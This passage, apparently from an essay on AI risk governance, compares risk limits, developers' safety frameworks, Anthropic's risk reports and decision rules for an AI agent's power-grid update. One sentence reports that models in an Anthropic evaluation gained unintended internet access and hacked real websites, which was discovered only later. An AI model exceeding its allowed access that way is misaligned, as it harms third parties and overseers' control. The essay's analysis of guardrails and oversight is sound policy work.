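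So both industries are better seen as precedents for requiring a risk calculation in addition to other safeguards, and neither is a precedent for a guardrail that approves an action only because its predicted risk is low. Limits on acceptable risk also vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million per year, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion per year, for certain installations in Switzerland.

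### What the EU and AI developers have adopted

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is voluntary, but companies can follow it to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, then compare the estimates with measurable tiers defined in advance. The code doesn't require a numerical limit on risk, because developers may state the probability in words, such as "unlikely", and must define the tiers in terms of capabilities, with risk estimates as an optional addition.

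Most developers' own policies are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and the median was 18%. No company stated the risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability.

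OpenAI and xAI specified a severity of harm but not what probability of such harm would be too high. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as stopping 99% of attempts to get around them, although it could test whether it met one.

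The scores measure what companies promise in these documents, not what they do. They also reflect the views of SaferAI, which carried out the study and favours quantitative risk management. A company that thought numerical limits were misleading would lose marks for leaving them out.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, after the scoring. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, and introduced regular risk reports that assess the overall danger. Anthropic (2026) says these reports "quantify risk", but the main claims in its August *Risk Report* (2026) use phrases like "very unlikely", "somewhat likely" and "low".

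That report breaks down the risk from *misalignment* (roughly, a model acting against its developers' intentions or ordinary ethics). It multiplies the probability of the problem by the expected harm and by the share of harm that safeguards fail to prevent. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this formula but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. Readers can't do the multiplication themselves, because "very unlikely" could mean one in 20 or one in 10,000.

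In August, Anthropic also raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating to reflect its uncertainty. In effect, it added a penalty for an estimate it could not fully support, though nobody can tell from verbal ratings how large that penalty was.

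Outsiders have begun to check these assessments. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its rating of "very low" for the risk from AI that automates research. The evaluators are not yet as independent as nuclear inspectors. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report, though it removed nothing from the review. Later reviews should have different terms.

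### What other rules need to know

To apply a capability threshold, a company needs to know what its model can do. Testing this before release is much easier than estimating the probability of a catastrophe, but it is becoming harder. In February 2026, Anthropic said that ruling out one threshold, for automating AI research, required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Capability thresholds can also bias a company's judgement. Williams and Freund report that crossing a threshold under Anthropic's old policy would have triggered costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one.

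A company can instead limit what a system can do, whatever its predicted risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes keeping models in isolated environments during research and adding safeguards that block certain actions. The company then needs to know whether the limits work. Mowshowitz notes that models in one Anthropic evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review. Still, engineers can test whether a computer is connected to the internet and disconnect it if it is.

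A worst-case rule uses the highest estimate from a set of plausible models, as in the harm bound for Scientist AI. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for several world models and recommend that models overestimate possible effects where feasible. Designers need to know which models to include, because too few may miss a danger and too many will block nearly everything new.

The last option is to keep the numerical limit but multiply each estimate by a penalty that depends on how well people have validated it. Bank regulators do something similar when they raise the multiplier on a bank's value-at-risk (VaR) after its losses exceed VaR too often. For a guardrail, designers could base the penalty on its largest errors in an artificial world with known probabilities. The penalty would give developers a reason to collect evidence. However, it would not cover mechanisms of harm missing from both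 the world model and the tests, so its size would partly be a guess.

### One software update under five rules

Suppose an AI agent proposes a software update for a power grid. The update would save $1 million but could cause a catastrophic blackout costing $10 billion. The world model puts the chance of a blackout at one in a million, below the limit of one in 100,000. But the evidence can't rule out that the true chance is 1,000 times higher, or one in 1,000.

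| Rule | What it needs to know | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical limit | The probability of a blackout | Approve |
| Numerical limit with a penalty of 1,000 | How wrong such estimates can be | Block |
| Worst case over plausible models | Which models are plausible | Block if any of them gives more than one in 100,000 |
| Capability threshold | What the agent is able to do | Approve if the agent is below the threshold, otherwise add safeguards such as human review |
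| Limit on what the agent can change | Whether a fault can spread through the grid | Install the update at one substation only |

The penalty and the worst-case rule both block the update here. With a penalty of 1,000, an action passes only if its estimate is below one in 100 million, whereas the worst-case rule would approve an action with an estimate of one in a million if it was safe under every plausible model. Engineers can reduce the penalty, however, by testing the steps that lead to a blackout. If they could show that the estimate was at most five times too low, the penalised figure would be five in a million, and the update would pass.

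Another approach is to average over the possible error. If there is a 1% chance that the estimate is 1,000 times too low and it is otherwise right, the overall probability is about 11 in a million. That is just above the limit, so the guardrail should block the update. But the expected loss is only about $110,000, so a company comparing costs and benefits would install the update. The company would refuse only if the chance of a thousandfold error were above about 10%. The limit and the cost-benefit comparison use the same probabilities and differ only in how much risk they accept. Neither helps determine whether the 1% is correct.

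The comparison also depends heavily on the size of the disaster. If a blackout cost $1 trillion, the company could justify saving $1 million only if the overall probability of a blackout were below one in a million, so even a small chance of a large error would be a reason to refuse.

### Warnings and refusals

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. A false alarm and a missed danger are often not equally bad. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Before *Challenger*'s last flight, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. They could not prove it, and after NASA officials objected, the company's managers overruled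 them.

Price suggests commercial aviation's safety record, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the whole species. People who dismiss such a danger therefore have a heavier burden of proof than people who raise it.

One objection is that anyone could then stop anything by describing a terrible enough outcome, a problem philosophers call *Pascal's mugging*. Price replies that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny. In 2026, for example, a leading Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*).

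That is a good reply for AI development as a whole, but not for a guardrail that checks single actions. Most actions have a tiny chance of causing a disaster, and we can always imagine a way for one to go wrong. The bar for blocking an action should therefore be higher than the bar for investigating it, because investigating is usually much less disruptive.

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 such updates a year. Ten of them have a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 billion blackout, and the others have a one in a million chance. Blocking all 1,000 would prevent about $110 million in expected losses but give up $1 billion in savings. Testing them all at $50,000 each would cost $50 million. If the tests identified the ten dangerous updates, the company could block only those, avoiding $100 million in expected losses and giving up $10 million in savings. Testing would then be better than either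 approving or blocking everything. If the tests missed the dangerous updates, the $50 million would be wasted.

Refusing an action can also be dangerous. If the update closes a security hole that gives attackers a one in 10,000 chance of causing a blackout, blocking the update makes the grid safer only if its own risk is higher than one in 10,000. An estimate of one in a million that could be 1,000 times too low doesn't show which risk is larger, and the estimate for the attackers is probably no more reliable. The operator could install the update at one substation first, as long as a fault there can't spread, and watch what happens before updating the rest.
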